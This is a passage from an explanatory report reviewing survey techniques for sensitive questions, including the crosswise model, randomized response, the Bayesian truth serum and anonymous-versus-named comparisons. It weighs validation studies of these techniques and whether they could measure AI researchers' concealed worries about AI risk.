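Even so, the crosswise model gives more precise estimates than a list experiment. In the earlier example of 2,000 respondents and a prevalence of 50%, the list experiment had a standard error of 4.1 points. A crosswise question with p = 0.25 would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so its variance would be about 30% as large.

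### The early evidence and the Mississippi vote

Early evidence on accuracy was favorable. In 2005 Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, combined six studies that checked individual answers against the truth and 32 that compared randomized response with other methods. They concluded that randomized response gave more valid data on average. But Höglinger and Jann point out that results varied a lot between studies and that most of the surveys were done face to face or on paper before 2000. The 32 comparisons also depend on the more-is-better assumption.

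The most encouraging later result comes from a November 2011 abortion referendum in Mississippi on whether to declare that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found 44% of likely voters against the measure, but 57.6% of voters rejected it. Many people in the conservative state apparently did not want to tell a pollster that they opposed it.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used public records to find people who had voted that day. They interviewed 2,655 of them by telephone in 19 counties where opposition was higher than the Republican vote would suggest, because they expected many people there to conceal how they had voted. For randomized response, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". The list experiment had four control items,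 such as discussing politics with family or friends.

They also ran an endorsement experiment, which measures opposition without asking about the vote. Half the respondents in this part rated the state's governor, Phil Bryant, and the other half rated him after hearing that he had campaigned for the measure. If this information made people like him less, they probably opposed the measure, so a statistical model estimates the share of opponents from the drop in ratings.

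| Method | Estimated share voting "no" | Average error across counties, in points | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official result | 65.3% | – | – |
| Direct question | 40% | −24 | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | −15 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 52% | +7 | under 1% |
| Randomized response | 63% | +4 | 13% |

The estimates in the second column are for all the counties combined. The county errors come from a separate model with weights for nonresponse, which is why the endorsement experiment's estimates are too low in one column and too high in the other. Its combined estimate comes from repeated samples of 940 people and has an interval of 43% to 63%.

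In the randomized-response survey, 68.5% of those who answered said "yes". Respondents whose coin landed heads account for 50 points of this, and doubling the remaining 18.5 gives 37% who voted "yes" and 63% who voted "no". The standard error is about 3 points. The list experiment was much less accurate. Rosenfeld and colleagues found signs of a design effect in it, which may be part of the reason.

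This is a strong result, but one reason for caution is that the coin toss protected people who had voted "yes", when those who had voted "no" were the ones who needed protection. If respondents followed the instructions, anyone who said "no" must have tossed tails and not voted "yes", so half of those who had voted "no" had to give an answer that revealed it. Perhaps the procedure made people feel safe even though it did not protect them.

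Another possibility is that some respondents said "no" out of confusion or habit, which would have moved the estimate toward the true figure. A practice round provides some evidence of this. People had to say "yes" if they had tossed heads or had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, so the right answer was always "yes", yet about 8% said "no". If 8% also said "no" to the main question regardless of the coin, the estimate should be about 51% rather than 63%. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found that counties with more such mistakes did not have higher estimates of opposition.

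Some respondents may also have said "heads" without tossing the coin, since 65% of those who told interviewers the result of their practice toss reported heads. When Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the result on that assumption, estimated opposition fell to 54.9%, which is still much closer to the official figure than the estimate from direct questioning. The survey's response rate was only 5.3%, so respondents may have voted differently from the electorate as a whole.

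Above all, this is only an aggregate-level validation, because nobody knows how each respondent voted.

### Two dice games

Höglinger and Jann's study can separate the two kinds of error. They recruited 6,505 online workers in 2013 and analysed the answers of 6,152. They used two dice games. In one, people predicted a die roll in their heads, and about 24% cheated. In the other, players won $2 for rolling a six on the screen. The website recorded each roll, so players could guess that someone might check, and only about 5% cheated. Afterwards the survey asked people whether they had been honest, either directly or with one of three forms of randomized response.

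| Question format | Cheats in the prediction game who were counted as cheats | Honest players in the prediction game who were counted as cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10% | near zero |
| Forced response | 9% | below zero |
| Unrelated question | 15% | near zero |
| Crosswise model | 28% | 11% |

Forced response was no better than asking directly. Its estimate for honest players was negative, which means some people who should have said "yes" refused to. The unrelated-question method did not have this problem, but it hardly helped, since the rise from 10% to 15% could easily be due to chance.

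The crosswise model's overall estimate that 15% of players cheated was by far the closest to the true rate of 24%. But out of every 100 players, it correctly counted about seven of the 24 cheats and wrongly counted about eight of the 76 honest players as cheats, so more than half of the players it counted had not cheated.

In the game with recorded rolls, about 71% of cheats admitted cheating when asked directly, perhaps because they realised that a lie could be caught, and the direct question's overall estimate was close to the true 5%. The crosswise model again counted about 12% of honest players as cheats, which made cheating look more than twice as common as it was. None of the indirect methods got more cheats to confess than the direct question did. Höglinger and Jann suggest that randomized response can make it safer to lie as well as to be honest.

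The researchers concluded that no variant beat direct questioning. The study involved a small sum of money and people who take many online surveys, so engineers might behave differently. Still, as in the Ugandan tax study, a higher total did not mean greater accuracy.

### Organ transplants and tropical diseases

If the crosswise model counts honest players as cheats, it should also overestimate how many people have very rare traits. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) tested this in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* with 1,685 members of a German online panel. They asked whether respondents had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is extremely rare in Germany. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%.

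The researchers also asked whether people had the German university entrance diploma, which they could check against the same people's earlier answers. The crosswise model misclassified 7% in one direction, but errors in the opposite direction cancelled this out, so its total was almost exactly right.

Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with dengue fever as a third item and added a list experiment. They surveyed 2,607 students at a German university and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. The crosswise estimates for the three conditions ranged from about 5% to 15% and averaged 10.7%. The average list estimate did not differ significantly from zero, although the estimate for having received an organ was 9.6% among Swiss respondents. Other researchers, by contrast, found false positives with lists in Singapore, New Zealand and London. List estimates are noisy, however, and may miss a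 modest rate of false positives.

Wolter and Diekmann traced the crosswise errors to two causes. The first is carelessness. Random answers distort the estimate as they do in a list experiment, and about 21% of people would have to answer at random to produce the average estimate of 10.7% for traits that nobody has. That is plausible for the Swiss panel, in which 58% spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, but speed did not predict errors among the students.

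The second cause is the harmless question. Researchers need to know how many people would answer "yes" to it, which can be hard to estimate. About 20% of birthdays fall between the 1st and the 6th of a month, but 27% of the Swiss respondents who answered directly said that their mother's did. Some people may not know the date or bother to remember it. If a researcher assumes 19.7% and the real figure is 27%, a trait that nobody has will appear to have a prevalence of (0.270 − 0.197)/(1 − 2 × 0.197), or 12%, even if everyone answers carefully. When Wolter and Diekmann used the shares that people actually reported, the students' false positives were no longer statistically significant, and the Swiss respondents' false positives shrank but did not disappear.

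### When honesty and carelessness point in opposite directions

Most studies that favour the crosswise model asked about rare and embarrassing behaviour, for which random answers and greater honesty both raise the estimate. Walzenbach and Hinz therefore looked for topics on which one would raise the estimate and the other would lower it. They ran five experiments in a panel survey in Konstanz, Germany.

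Giving blood is admirable but uncommon. If the crosswise model makes people more honest, it should lower the estimate of how many have done it, whereas random answers would raise it. The estimate rose from 11% with the direct question to 22% with the crosswise model. Red Cross figures suggest that the true rate is below 4%. Crossing the road on a red light is frowned upon but common, so more honesty should raise that estimate, whereas random answers would lower it. It barely changed, from 90% to 89%.

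None of the five experiments gave clear evidence of greater honesty. People who had answered crosswise questions in earlier years did no better than newcomers. Walzenbach and Hinz advise against using the method in surveys of the general public.

If only a minority of AI researchers secretly hold an alarming belief, a crosswise estimate above the direct one could reflect either more honest answers or careless ones. A higher crosswise estimate would be hard to attribute to random answers only if most of the researchers held the belief. Surveyors cannot know beforehand whether most do, although a direct figure above 50% would suggest it.

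### Why the technique can backfire

Forced response sometimes gives lower estimates than a direct question, and carelessness does not explain this. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on the problem, which showed that people worried that others would read an innocent answer as an admission. In several of the experiments, randomized response gave lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions, and some estimates were negative.

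The problem went away when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it as desirable. This fits the explanation, because people don't mind being wrongly suspected of something admirable. John and colleagues also tried to calm these fears with a simple change, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Randomized response can work, though. In *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, Blume, Lai and Lim turned Warner's design into a laboratory game and found that people told the truth more often with randomization than without it. That result may not carry over to a workplace survey, which is quite different from a game with clear rules.

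For AI risk, the direction of the error would depend on the workplace. At a company where alarm is unwelcome, an unworried engineer might refuse to give a forced "yes", and the estimate of alarm would be too low. On a safety team where everyone admires concern, she might refuse to give a forced "no" instead, and the estimate would be too high.

### The defence of the crosswise model

Supporters of the crosswise model think it avoids this problem because neither "same" nor "different" sounds like a confession. Hoffmann and colleagues add that some people with the trait will give each answer, so neither is safe. One answer is still safer than the other, as the table above shows, but they doubt that many respondents could work out which. That may be true of the general public, but AI researchers use probability at work, and some would probably work it out quickly.

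Hoffmann and colleagues tested the argument by asking 1,946 German students whether they had crossed on a red light in front of children. They told half to answer honestly and the other half to make a good impression. The second instruction sharply lowered the number who admitted it when asked directly but did not affect the crosswise estimate. Students also thought the crosswise format was more confidential. The format therefore seems to make deliberate faking difficult. But the instruction would also have had no effect if students had answered at random, and the study had no record of how many had really crossed, so its claim that the higher crosswise figure was more accurate is an assumption.

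They make a better point about totals, citing a study which found that when an embarrassing trait's prevalence is well above zero, the crosswise model still misses more people who have the trait than it wrongly counts. Its estimate is then too low, but closer to the truth than the direct one. The prediction game fits this pattern, with a true figure of 24%, a crosswise estimate of 15% and a direct estimate of 2%. The game with recorded rolls does not, because few people cheated and most who did admitted it. Someone who wants only a rough total might reasonably prefer the crosswise model if they already know that the trait is common and that people deny it, but a survey of hidden beliefs about AI is supposed to establish both of those facts.

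One attempt to repair the method is an extended form that randomly splits respondents into two groups and reverses the harmless question for one of them. The first group might consider whether their mother was born in January or February, and the second whether she was born in any other month. If everyone follows the instructions, both groups' answers should produce the same estimate.

This check detects people who always pick the same option. Suppose nobody has the trait, 10% of people always say "same", and the answer to the harmless question is "yes" for 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The estimates will be about −3% and +13%, and the gap between them reveals the problem. The check does not detect random answers, because they pull both estimates towards 50% by the same amount. In Wolter and Diekmann's surveys, questions with a common "yes" produced false-positive rates about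 12 points higher than those with a rare one, so random answering cannot have been the only problem.

Bias-corrected forms instead estimate λ, the share who answer at random, and remove its effect. If m is the uncorrected crosswise estimate, the corrected one is

π\* = (m − λ/2) / (1 − λ).

λ, the share of people who answer at random, is hard to estimate. Schnapp proposed asking people whether they had answered at random. When Wolter and Diekmann tried this, fewer than 5% of the Swiss panel admitted it for any item, and the correction made little difference. They say the correction might work with a better measure of λ. A placebo item can provide one, because its expected estimate is λ/2 if random answers are the only source of error. If 8% of people appear to have had an organ transplant, λ is 16%, and an estimate of 20% for the sensitive item falls to about 14%.

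The correction answers part of the criticism by removing the false positives that come from random answers, provided that people are equally careless on both items and the researcher has the right figure for the harmless question. It doesn't correct for people who understand the instructions and still lie. In the prediction game, honest players had a false-positive rate of 10.7%, which implies a λ of about 21%. The correction would lower the crosswise estimate from 15% to about 5%, although 24% of players had actually cheated.

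## Does the Bayesian truth serum make people answer honestly?

List experiments and randomized response try to make honesty safe by hiding each person's answer, while the Bayesian truth serum tries to reward honesty. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed the method in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as what somebody privately believes. It leaves respondents as exposed as a direct question does, but offers a reward that may outweigh the drawbacks of giving an unwelcome answer. Early experiments were encouraging, but the two most carefully planned tests found no benefit.

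### How the scores work

Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) describes a two-part score.

The information score depends on the answer. Anyone who chooses answer k earns

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who chose that answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for it. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so predictions of 10% and 40% have a geometric mean of 20%.

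Suppose a survey asks engineers at an AI company whether its next model could cause a catastrophe, and asks them to predict how many will say "yes". If 30% say "yes" and the geometric mean of their predictions was 20%, each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. If everyone had predicted 20% "yes" and 80% "no", each "no" would score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. "Yes" scores higher, even though fewer engineers chose it, because it was more common than they predicted. Prelec calls such answers "surprisingly common".

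The prediction score depends on how accurate the person's own predictions yₖ were:

Σ x̄ₖ · ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ), added up over all the answers.

A perfect prediction earns zero, and any other prediction earns less. An engineer who predicted 20% "yes" when the true figure was 30% gets −0.03, and one who predicted 5% gets −0.32. Researchers add the two parts together, sometimes after multiplying the prediction score by a constant. If the constant is 1, all respondents' scores add up to zero.

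Everyone who says "yes" earns the same information score, whether or not they mean it. The scores therefore cannot identify individual liars, and they do not correct the estimate of prevalence as the formulas for randomized response do. The serum can only give people a reason to answer honestly.

### Why honesty can pay

The reward works because people's own views affect what they expect others to think. Suppose everyone at the company starts out thinking that the share of staff who consider the model dangerous is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. An engineer who considers it dangerous treats her own view as evidence about her colleagues' views. By Bayes' rule, she puts the chance of the higher figure at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and expects 50% of staff to agree with her. An engineer who doesn't consider it dangerous puts that chance at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one in three, and expects 33% of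 staff to consider it dangerous.

If everybody answers and predicts honestly, the information scores in a large company are as follows.

| Answer | Score if 60% of staff are worried | Score if 20% of staff are worried |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is dangerous" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| "No, it is not" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

The worried engineer thinks the first column is three times as likely as the second. She expects to earn 0.11 on average by saying "yes" and −0.19 by saying "no". The unworried engineer expects −0.28 from "yes" and 0.05 from "no". Both therefore expect to earn more by telling the truth.

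The worried engineer thinks that her unworried colleagues underestimate how many people share her worry, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. The unworried engineer likewise expects "no" to be more common than predicted. Neither can gain by lying as long as the others are honest, so honest answering is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The prediction score makes honest predictions the best choice too.

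### What the theorem assumes

Prelec's theorem holds for an infinite sample, in which no single person can change the averages. Later versions of the method work with small groups, and one of them omits the prediction question, so the infinite sample is the least troublesome assumption.

Prelec also assumes a common prior, meaning that all respondents start with the same beliefs about how widespread each view might be and differ only because of their own views. The researcher does not need to know those starting beliefs. The assumption is doubtful at an AI company, where a safety researcher and a salesperson have heard very different conversations. An engineer who worries about the model may also think she is unusually anxious and expect her colleagues to overestimate how many people share her worry. She would then expect admitting it to earn a low score, which would give her a reason to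 lie.

For concealed beliefs, the most important assumption is that respondents care only about their score. In the example above, honesty raises the worried engineer's expected score by 0.30, which is worth $3 if each point is worth $10. If she thinks an honest answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing her $100,000, her expected loss from answering honestly is $100, and some AI company staff have far more than $100,000 at stake. A large enough payment could outweigh the expected loss, but the online experiments described below offered bonuses of at most $1.50.

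Honesty is also only one of the possible equilibria. Prelec describes it as the unique strict equilibrium "modulo permutations", where "strict" means that anyone who departs from it expects a lower score. "Modulo permutations" allows for equilibria in which people swap the labels. If every worried engineer said "no", every unworried one said "yes", and all of them expected this, the scores would be the same as if everyone were honest, though this is unlikely to happen by accident.

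Equilibria that are not strict seem more realistic. For example, bored respondents might all choose their answers by tossing a coin and predict 50% for each answer. Both answers would then earn ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, so nobody could gain by reading the question.

Widespread denial can also sustain itself in practice. Some surveys, including the one in Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), make respondents predict at least 1% for every answer, because a single prediction of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Suppose that all 1,000 employees of a company say "no" and predict the minimum of 1% for "yes". If one of them instead admits to being worried, the share saying "yes" is 0.1%, and her information score is ln(0.001/0.01) = −2.30. She would have scored much higher by saying "no". But a small group could reverse this incentive. If 20 employees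 said "yes" and the predictions stayed the same, each would score ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69.

### What respondents are told

Hardly any respondents do these calculations. Researchers usually tell them that MIT scientists have developed an algorithm for detecting truthful answers, that the journal *Science* published it, and that people with high scores will receive a bonus. They do not explain the formula. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method in his slides.

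When a survey uses the serum this way, respondents may earn more money, have to think about what others will say, and are told that a computer can judge their honesty. Any of these could affect their answers even if the formula were nonsense, so the most informative tests also include some of these features in the comparison group.

### Psychologists and questionable research practices

The best-known application is a survey that Prelec and two colleagues published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, from leaving out inconvenient measurements to inventing data. About 36% responded, and a third of those did not finish.

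The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay people according to their scores. Instead, they promised a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful they were, as measured by the serum, and gave them a link to the *Science* article. They told the control group only that there would be a donation. Anyone who wanted to pay AI staff individually for honest answers would have the same problem, because they would need to know who gave which answers.

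| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
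| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Leaving out falsification, the average admission rate was 33.0% in the control group and 36.6% with the serum. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the ten differences were statistically significant, those for stopping data collection early and for claiming to have predicted an unexpected result.

The researchers also found that the serum had the largest relative effect on answers about the practices that respondents considered hardest to defend. We would expect this if the serum reduces lying, because people have more reason to lie about such practices. But the pattern depends heavily on the question about falsifying data, to which very few people in either group answered "yes", and it is no longer statistically significant without that question.

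The promise of a larger donation or the claim about the algorithm could explain the higher admission rates, but the prediction task cannot, because both groups answered the same questions about their colleagues. No records show what the psychologists had actually done, so the only reason to call the higher rates more accurate is the more-is-better assumption. That assumption is fairly safe here, since few scientists would confess to misconduct they had not committed. Careless answers could inflate the rates for rare practices, but they would have to be more frequent in the truth-serum group to explain the difference.

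### Coins and dice

Games of chance provide a better check because researchers know what results to expect if everyone is honest. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 online workers to toss a coin five times in private and paid them one cent for every head they reported. Workers in the truth-serum group read about the algorithm and could earn another 50 cents if they scored in the top third.

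Tails made up 43% of the reported tosses in the control group and 47% with the serum, compared with the 50% expected from honest reports. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, they misreported 14% of their tails without the serum and 6% with it. Chance is very unlikely to explain this large reduction in lying.

In a second experiment, participants rolled dice and earned one cent for each spot they reported. One of the two truth-serum groups saw each option's information score before choosing, while the other knew about the algorithm but saw no scores. Both groups exaggerated less than the control group, though neither was fully honest. On individual rolls, the group that saw the scores was slightly more honest than the other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

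Extra money does not explain these results. Frank and colleagues ran additional control groups whose pay matched what people could expect to earn with the serum, and these groups were no more honest than the other control groups. The prediction task does not explain the results either, because people in the control groups also made predictions. In the coin experiment, they did so after reporting their tosses.

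The remaining possible explanations for the improvement are the claim about lie detection and the bonus that went with it. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that where people saw no scores, the improvement may reflect "nothing more than the threat of an honesty measuring algorithm", and that the threat of an angry god might work equally well.

The theorem also gives a reason to doubt that the formula made people more honest about their coin tosses. It requires that people with different answers have different expectations about everybody else. A worried engineer can learn something about her colleagues from her own worry, but someone who tosses tails learns nothing about other people's tosses. If everyone were honest, heads and tails would each make up half of the reports, everyone would predict this, and both answers would score zero. The formula gives no clear reward for honestly reporting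 a fair coin toss, so the greater honesty probably came from what people had been told.

One small experiment suggests otherwise. Schoenegger and Verheyen describe a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec that included 27 people who were paid based on their scores but weren't told how the scores worked or asked to be honest. The incentive to tell the truth still seemed to work. However, participants in the study became more truthful as they received feedback on their earnings, and people who answer a workplace survey once can't learn this way.

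In all these games, everyone had the same reason to lie in the same direction. Frank and colleagues say they do not know how the serum would perform when respondents have opposing motives, such as on a politically polarised question. Respondents probably also have opposing motives on questions about AI risk.

### Two registered reports

Both registered reports on the Bayesian truth serum had disappointing results. In a registered report, researchers submit their hypotheses and analysis plan for peer review before collecting any data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a planned one.

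Schoenegger had found in an earlier study that the serum changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, such as whether torture can be permissible. He and Verheyen repeated the study with 706 people in Britain, whom they divided into four groups:

- 178 people received only the basic payment;
- 185 could earn a £1 bonus for "quality" responses, without any mention of truth detection;
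- 173 predicted other people's answers to each question as they went along, but could not earn a bonus;
- 170 received the full truth serum, with the predictions, the bonus and the claim about the algorithm.

The first two groups also made predictions, but only after they had answered every question. This kept the survey the same length for everyone without affecting their answers.

The serum group did not differ significantly from the basic group on any of the seven questions, although one difference came very close. A few other comparisons between groups were significant. For example, people who made predictions as they went along answered one question differently from the basic group. But these tests treated one group's answers as if they had no sampling error, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used tests that allow for error in both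 groups, they found no significant differences.

The study found that the serum has at most a small effect on answers to philosophical questions, such as those about truth or free will, but it did not rule out that the serum works in other settings. Few people have a reason to lie about these questions, so the study mainly tested whether the serum makes people answer more carefully. It provides little evidence on whether the serum gets people to admit beliefs they are afraid to reveal.

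The second registered report, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), did ask about sensitive opinions. It recruited 877 people from six English-speaking countries through an online panel. All participants rated their agreement with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups", from one to five, and predicted how other people would answer. Two of the three groups also read about the algorithm and could earn up to £1 extra if they scored in the top half. One of these groups received part of its bonus halfway through, to convince people that the payments were real.

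The serum reduced agreement with the undesirable statements, although Neville and Williams had expected it to increase agreement. Totals could range from 10 to 50, and the average was 25.0 in the ordinary group, 23.1 with the serum, and 22.9 with the serum and the early payment. The difference of about two points is roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. Adding the early payment made no detectable difference.

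They suggest two explanations. One is that people who knew the researchers would score their answers tried harder to make a good impression. If so, the serum made the bias worse. The other is that the researchers had misjudged which answers were undesirable. One statement was that younger people are usually more productive at work than older people. Two-thirds of the sample were between 25 and 44, so agreeing may have been the conventional answer. Lower agreement could then mean more honest answers.

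The serum groups may instead have read more carefully. Someone who answers at random scores 30 on average, so random answers raise the total. If random answers alone caused the difference, up to 29% of the ordinary group would have to have answered at random, assuming nobody in the serum groups did. That seems a lot, and the serum groups did not take longer over the survey as a whole.

The apparent backfire needs confirmation, because Neville and Williams had planned to test only for an increase. Espinosa (2025), who oversaw the peer review, defends this choice in *Do interim payments promote honesty in self-report?* on the grounds that the theory clearly predicted an increase, and treats the decrease as exploratory evidence for a future study to test. One reviewer objected that a one-sided test was unwise for a method that might plausibly backfire. Whether or not the decrease is real, the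 study does not support the claim that the serum gets people to admit to unpopular opinions.

### Pay, predictions and the threat of detection

Taken together, the four studies make it possible to say something about each ingredient of the serum.

| Ingredient | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | Higher-paid control groups in Frank and colleagues | No more honest |
| Extra pay | Bonus group against basic group in Schoenegger and Verheyen | No significant difference |
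| Prediction task | Prediction group against basic group in Schoenegger and Verheyen | One question out of seven, and none in the stricter tests |
| Visible scores | Scores shown or hidden in the dice game of Frank and colleagues | No significant difference on individual rolls |
| Claim about the algorithm, with a bonus or donation | Psychologists' survey | Somewhat more admissions |
| Claim about the algorithm, with a bonus | Coin tosses in Frank and colleagues | Less lying |
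| Claim about the algorithm, with a bonus | Neville and Williams | Less agreement with undesirable statements |

The only substantial effects are in the last three rows, and they all come from groups that were told about truth detection. None of the four studies had a group that read the same claim but received its bonuses by lottery, so nobody can tell whether Prelec's formula contributes anything beyond the claim.

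If the serum works mainly because respondents believe the claim that it detects lies, it is a poor choice for AI researchers. Many of them could look up the formula in a few minutes and see that it cannot detect whether an individual is lying. An engineer who does believe the claim might be alarmed that somebody is analysing her answers for signs of dishonesty, and she may well become more guarded. The lower scores in Neville and Williams's study are consistent with that reaction but do not establish it.

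### What predictions reveal about colleagues

The prediction question is useful even if the scoring rule is not, because it shows whether people know what their colleagues think. Suppose 30% of a company's staff say in an anonymous survey that the next model is dangerous, but staff predict, on average, that 15% will say so. They may have underestimated the number because people hide their concern at work, or because the subject rarely comes up.

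This comparison should use the ordinary average of the predictions, because the geometric mean can mislead. Suppose 30% of staff answer "yes", and half the staff predict 10% while the other half predict 50%. The ordinary average of the predictions is 30%, which is exactly right, but the geometric mean is only 22%, so "yes" gets an information score of 0.29. "No" also gets a positive score, 0.04, so both answers look surprisingly common even though the predictions were right on average.

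A prediction that is too high is harder to interpret. If 30% say "yes" and the average prediction is 50%, some respondents may have hidden their own worry while correctly sensing it in others. But they may just as well have overestimated how worried their colleagues are. The wording of the prediction question also matters. Prelec's method asks people to predict how others will answer, so an engineer who expects her worried colleagues to lie should predict that they will say "no".

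The psychologists' survey dealt with this by asking respondents to estimate separately what percentage of other psychologists had engaged in each practice and what percentage of those who had would admit it. Dividing the share who admitted a practice by the second estimate gives another estimate of prevalence. If 20% admit a practice and people think half of those who engaged in it would admit it, the implied prevalence is 40%.

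Prelec and his colleagues then took the geometric mean of the self-reports and the two estimates based on respondents' colleagues. The result was 67% for reporting only successful studies, compared with 50% who admitted it in the truth-serum group, and 9% for falsifying data, compared with 1.7%. For the mean to reach 9%, the two estimates based on respondents' colleagues must have averaged about 20%.

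It is hard to believe that one psychologist in five has made up data. Hundreds of people may hear about the same notorious fraud, and each may raise their estimate of how common fraud is. Dividing the admission rate by a guess at how many culprits would confess is also risky when the guess is small. If 1.7% admit falsifying data, the implied prevalence is 17% if people think 10% of culprits would confess and 34% if they think 5% would, and nobody has a good basis for choosing between those guesses.

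These problems are probably worse for AI risk. A scientist may see a colleague drop an awkward result from a paper, but she can only infer his beliefs about the future of AI from what he says. Her estimate will miss those beliefs if he hides them well, and she may mistake a bad mood for a considered opinion if he complains about the company over lunch.

People may be more reliable when they describe a small group they know. Prelec cites research by Galesic and colleagues in which asking voters about their friends, family and colleagues improved forecasts of the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections. An engineer who hides her fear of AI from her manager might tell two friends on her team, and they could report it without naming her. But researchers could check the election forecasts against the votes, and they have no such check for beliefs about AI. Social circles within a company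 also overlap, so 20 respondents may all be describing the same outspoken colleague.

Prelec has also proposed using predictions to find out which answer is correct. When he and his colleagues asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 67% said "yes" and 33% said "no", but respondents had predicted that only 23% would say "no". The correct answer was "no", the one that was more common than predicted. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also knew that many others would get it wrong, while those who chose Philadelphia had no reason to expect much disagreement.

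A survey about AI catastrophe shouldn't be read the same way, because the method finds the truth only if respondents' opinions together contain enough information to settle the question. Some people know the capital of Pennsylvania, but it is far from clear that anyone knows how dangerous advanced AI will be. If more researchers are alarmed than their colleagues expected, the colleagues have misjudged them, but the researchers may still be wrong about AI.

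## What does a gap between anonymous and attributed answers measure?

Researchers can also look for concealment without lists, dice or scoring rules, by comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names. The difference is the anonymous–attributed gap. If 40% of a company's staff say anonymously that its next model is dangerous and 10% say so by name, the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the anonymous figure gives an estimate that three-quarters of the worried staff are hiding their views, but this may be badly wrong, depending on where the two figures come from and how honest the anonymous answers are.

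### Experiments and observational comparisons

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to answer anonymously or by name and ask everyone the same question at the same time. The two groups should be alike apart from chance, so a difference between their answers comes from the loss of anonymity.

In an observational comparison, researchers set an anonymous survey beside public statements, such as speeches or signed letters. This is often the only option, because few employers would let outsiders run the experiment. Evidence of this kind includes anonymous signatures and interviews from AI staff, and the published transcripts of central bank meetings. But the two figures being compared usually differ in several ways at once.

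Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff believe its next model could cause a catastrophe. Worried staff are more likely to answer an anonymous survey about it, so 150 of them respond, along with 225 of the other 700. As a result, 40% of respondents are worried. Only 10% of the staff who talk about the model in public call a catastrophe likely. The table shows one hypothetical way the figure could fall from 40% to 10%.

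| Who answers, and how | Share worried | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the anonymous survey | 40% | – |
| All staff, if they had taken it | 30% | Worried staff were keener to respond |
| Staff who speak in public, if they had taken it | 25% | Senior people do most of the talking |
| The same speakers, asked if a catastrophe is "likely" instead of possible | 18% | Question wording |
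| The same speakers, after time to think | 15% | A considered answer replaces a quick one |
| What they say in public | 10% | Concealment |

Concealment accounts for only five of the 30 points, but an analyst would see just the first and last figures. The other differences could also hide concealment by shrinking the gap. For example, if worried staff had been too nervous to open the survey, the first figure would have been below 30%.

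An experiment removes most of these problems, but people can still refuse to answer after they learn which group they are in. If only worried people refuse to answer by name, the share of named answers that express worry falls, and a gap appears even though nobody has lied.

Refusals can also hide a gap. Suppose each group has 600 people, of whom 180 are worried. Everyone in the anonymous group answers honestly, so 30% say they are worried. In the named group, 120 of the worried people and 280 of the other 420 refuse to answer, and the rest answer honestly. Then 60 of the 200 answers are "yes", which is also 30%, so there is no gap even though two-thirds of the worried people in the named group refused to answer. Researchers should therefore report how many people refused in each group, and how much the result would change if all of them held the belief or if none did.

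Outside surveys, both kinds of change can happen together. Morales and Samahita found that progressives were more willing to publish their political views on social media, and that people who knew their views might become public expressed less conservative ones. The published posts alone show only the combined result.

### A one-word change at a business school

Bursztyn, Fujiwara and Pallais (2017), in *'Acting Wife'*, used both designs to test whether single women play down their ambition in front of possible partners. They first compared students' grades at an elite US business school. Unmarried women scored about the same as married women on exams and problem sets, which classmates do not see (averages of 79.2 and 79.8 out of 100), but lower in class participation, which everyone sees (71.4 and 77.5).

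This is an observational comparison, although a good one, because the same women took the same course. The married women were about two years older and less often US citizens, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the result. The two groups might still have differed in something the school did not record, such as confidence.

The experiment deals with that objection. On the first day of the programme, a career counsellor asked new students to fill in a questionnaire about the jobs they wanted, and 355 of them, 98% of the class, did so. They believed that the career office would use their answers to find them summer internships. On half the questionnaires, students read that the class would later discuss "your" answers. The other half had "anonymized" in place of "your" and were otherwise identical.

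| Average answer from single women | "Anonymized" version | "Your" version |
|---|---|---|
| Desired annual pay | $131,000 | about $113,000 |
| Days a month willing to travel | 14 | about 7 |
| Hours a week willing to work | 52 | about 48 |

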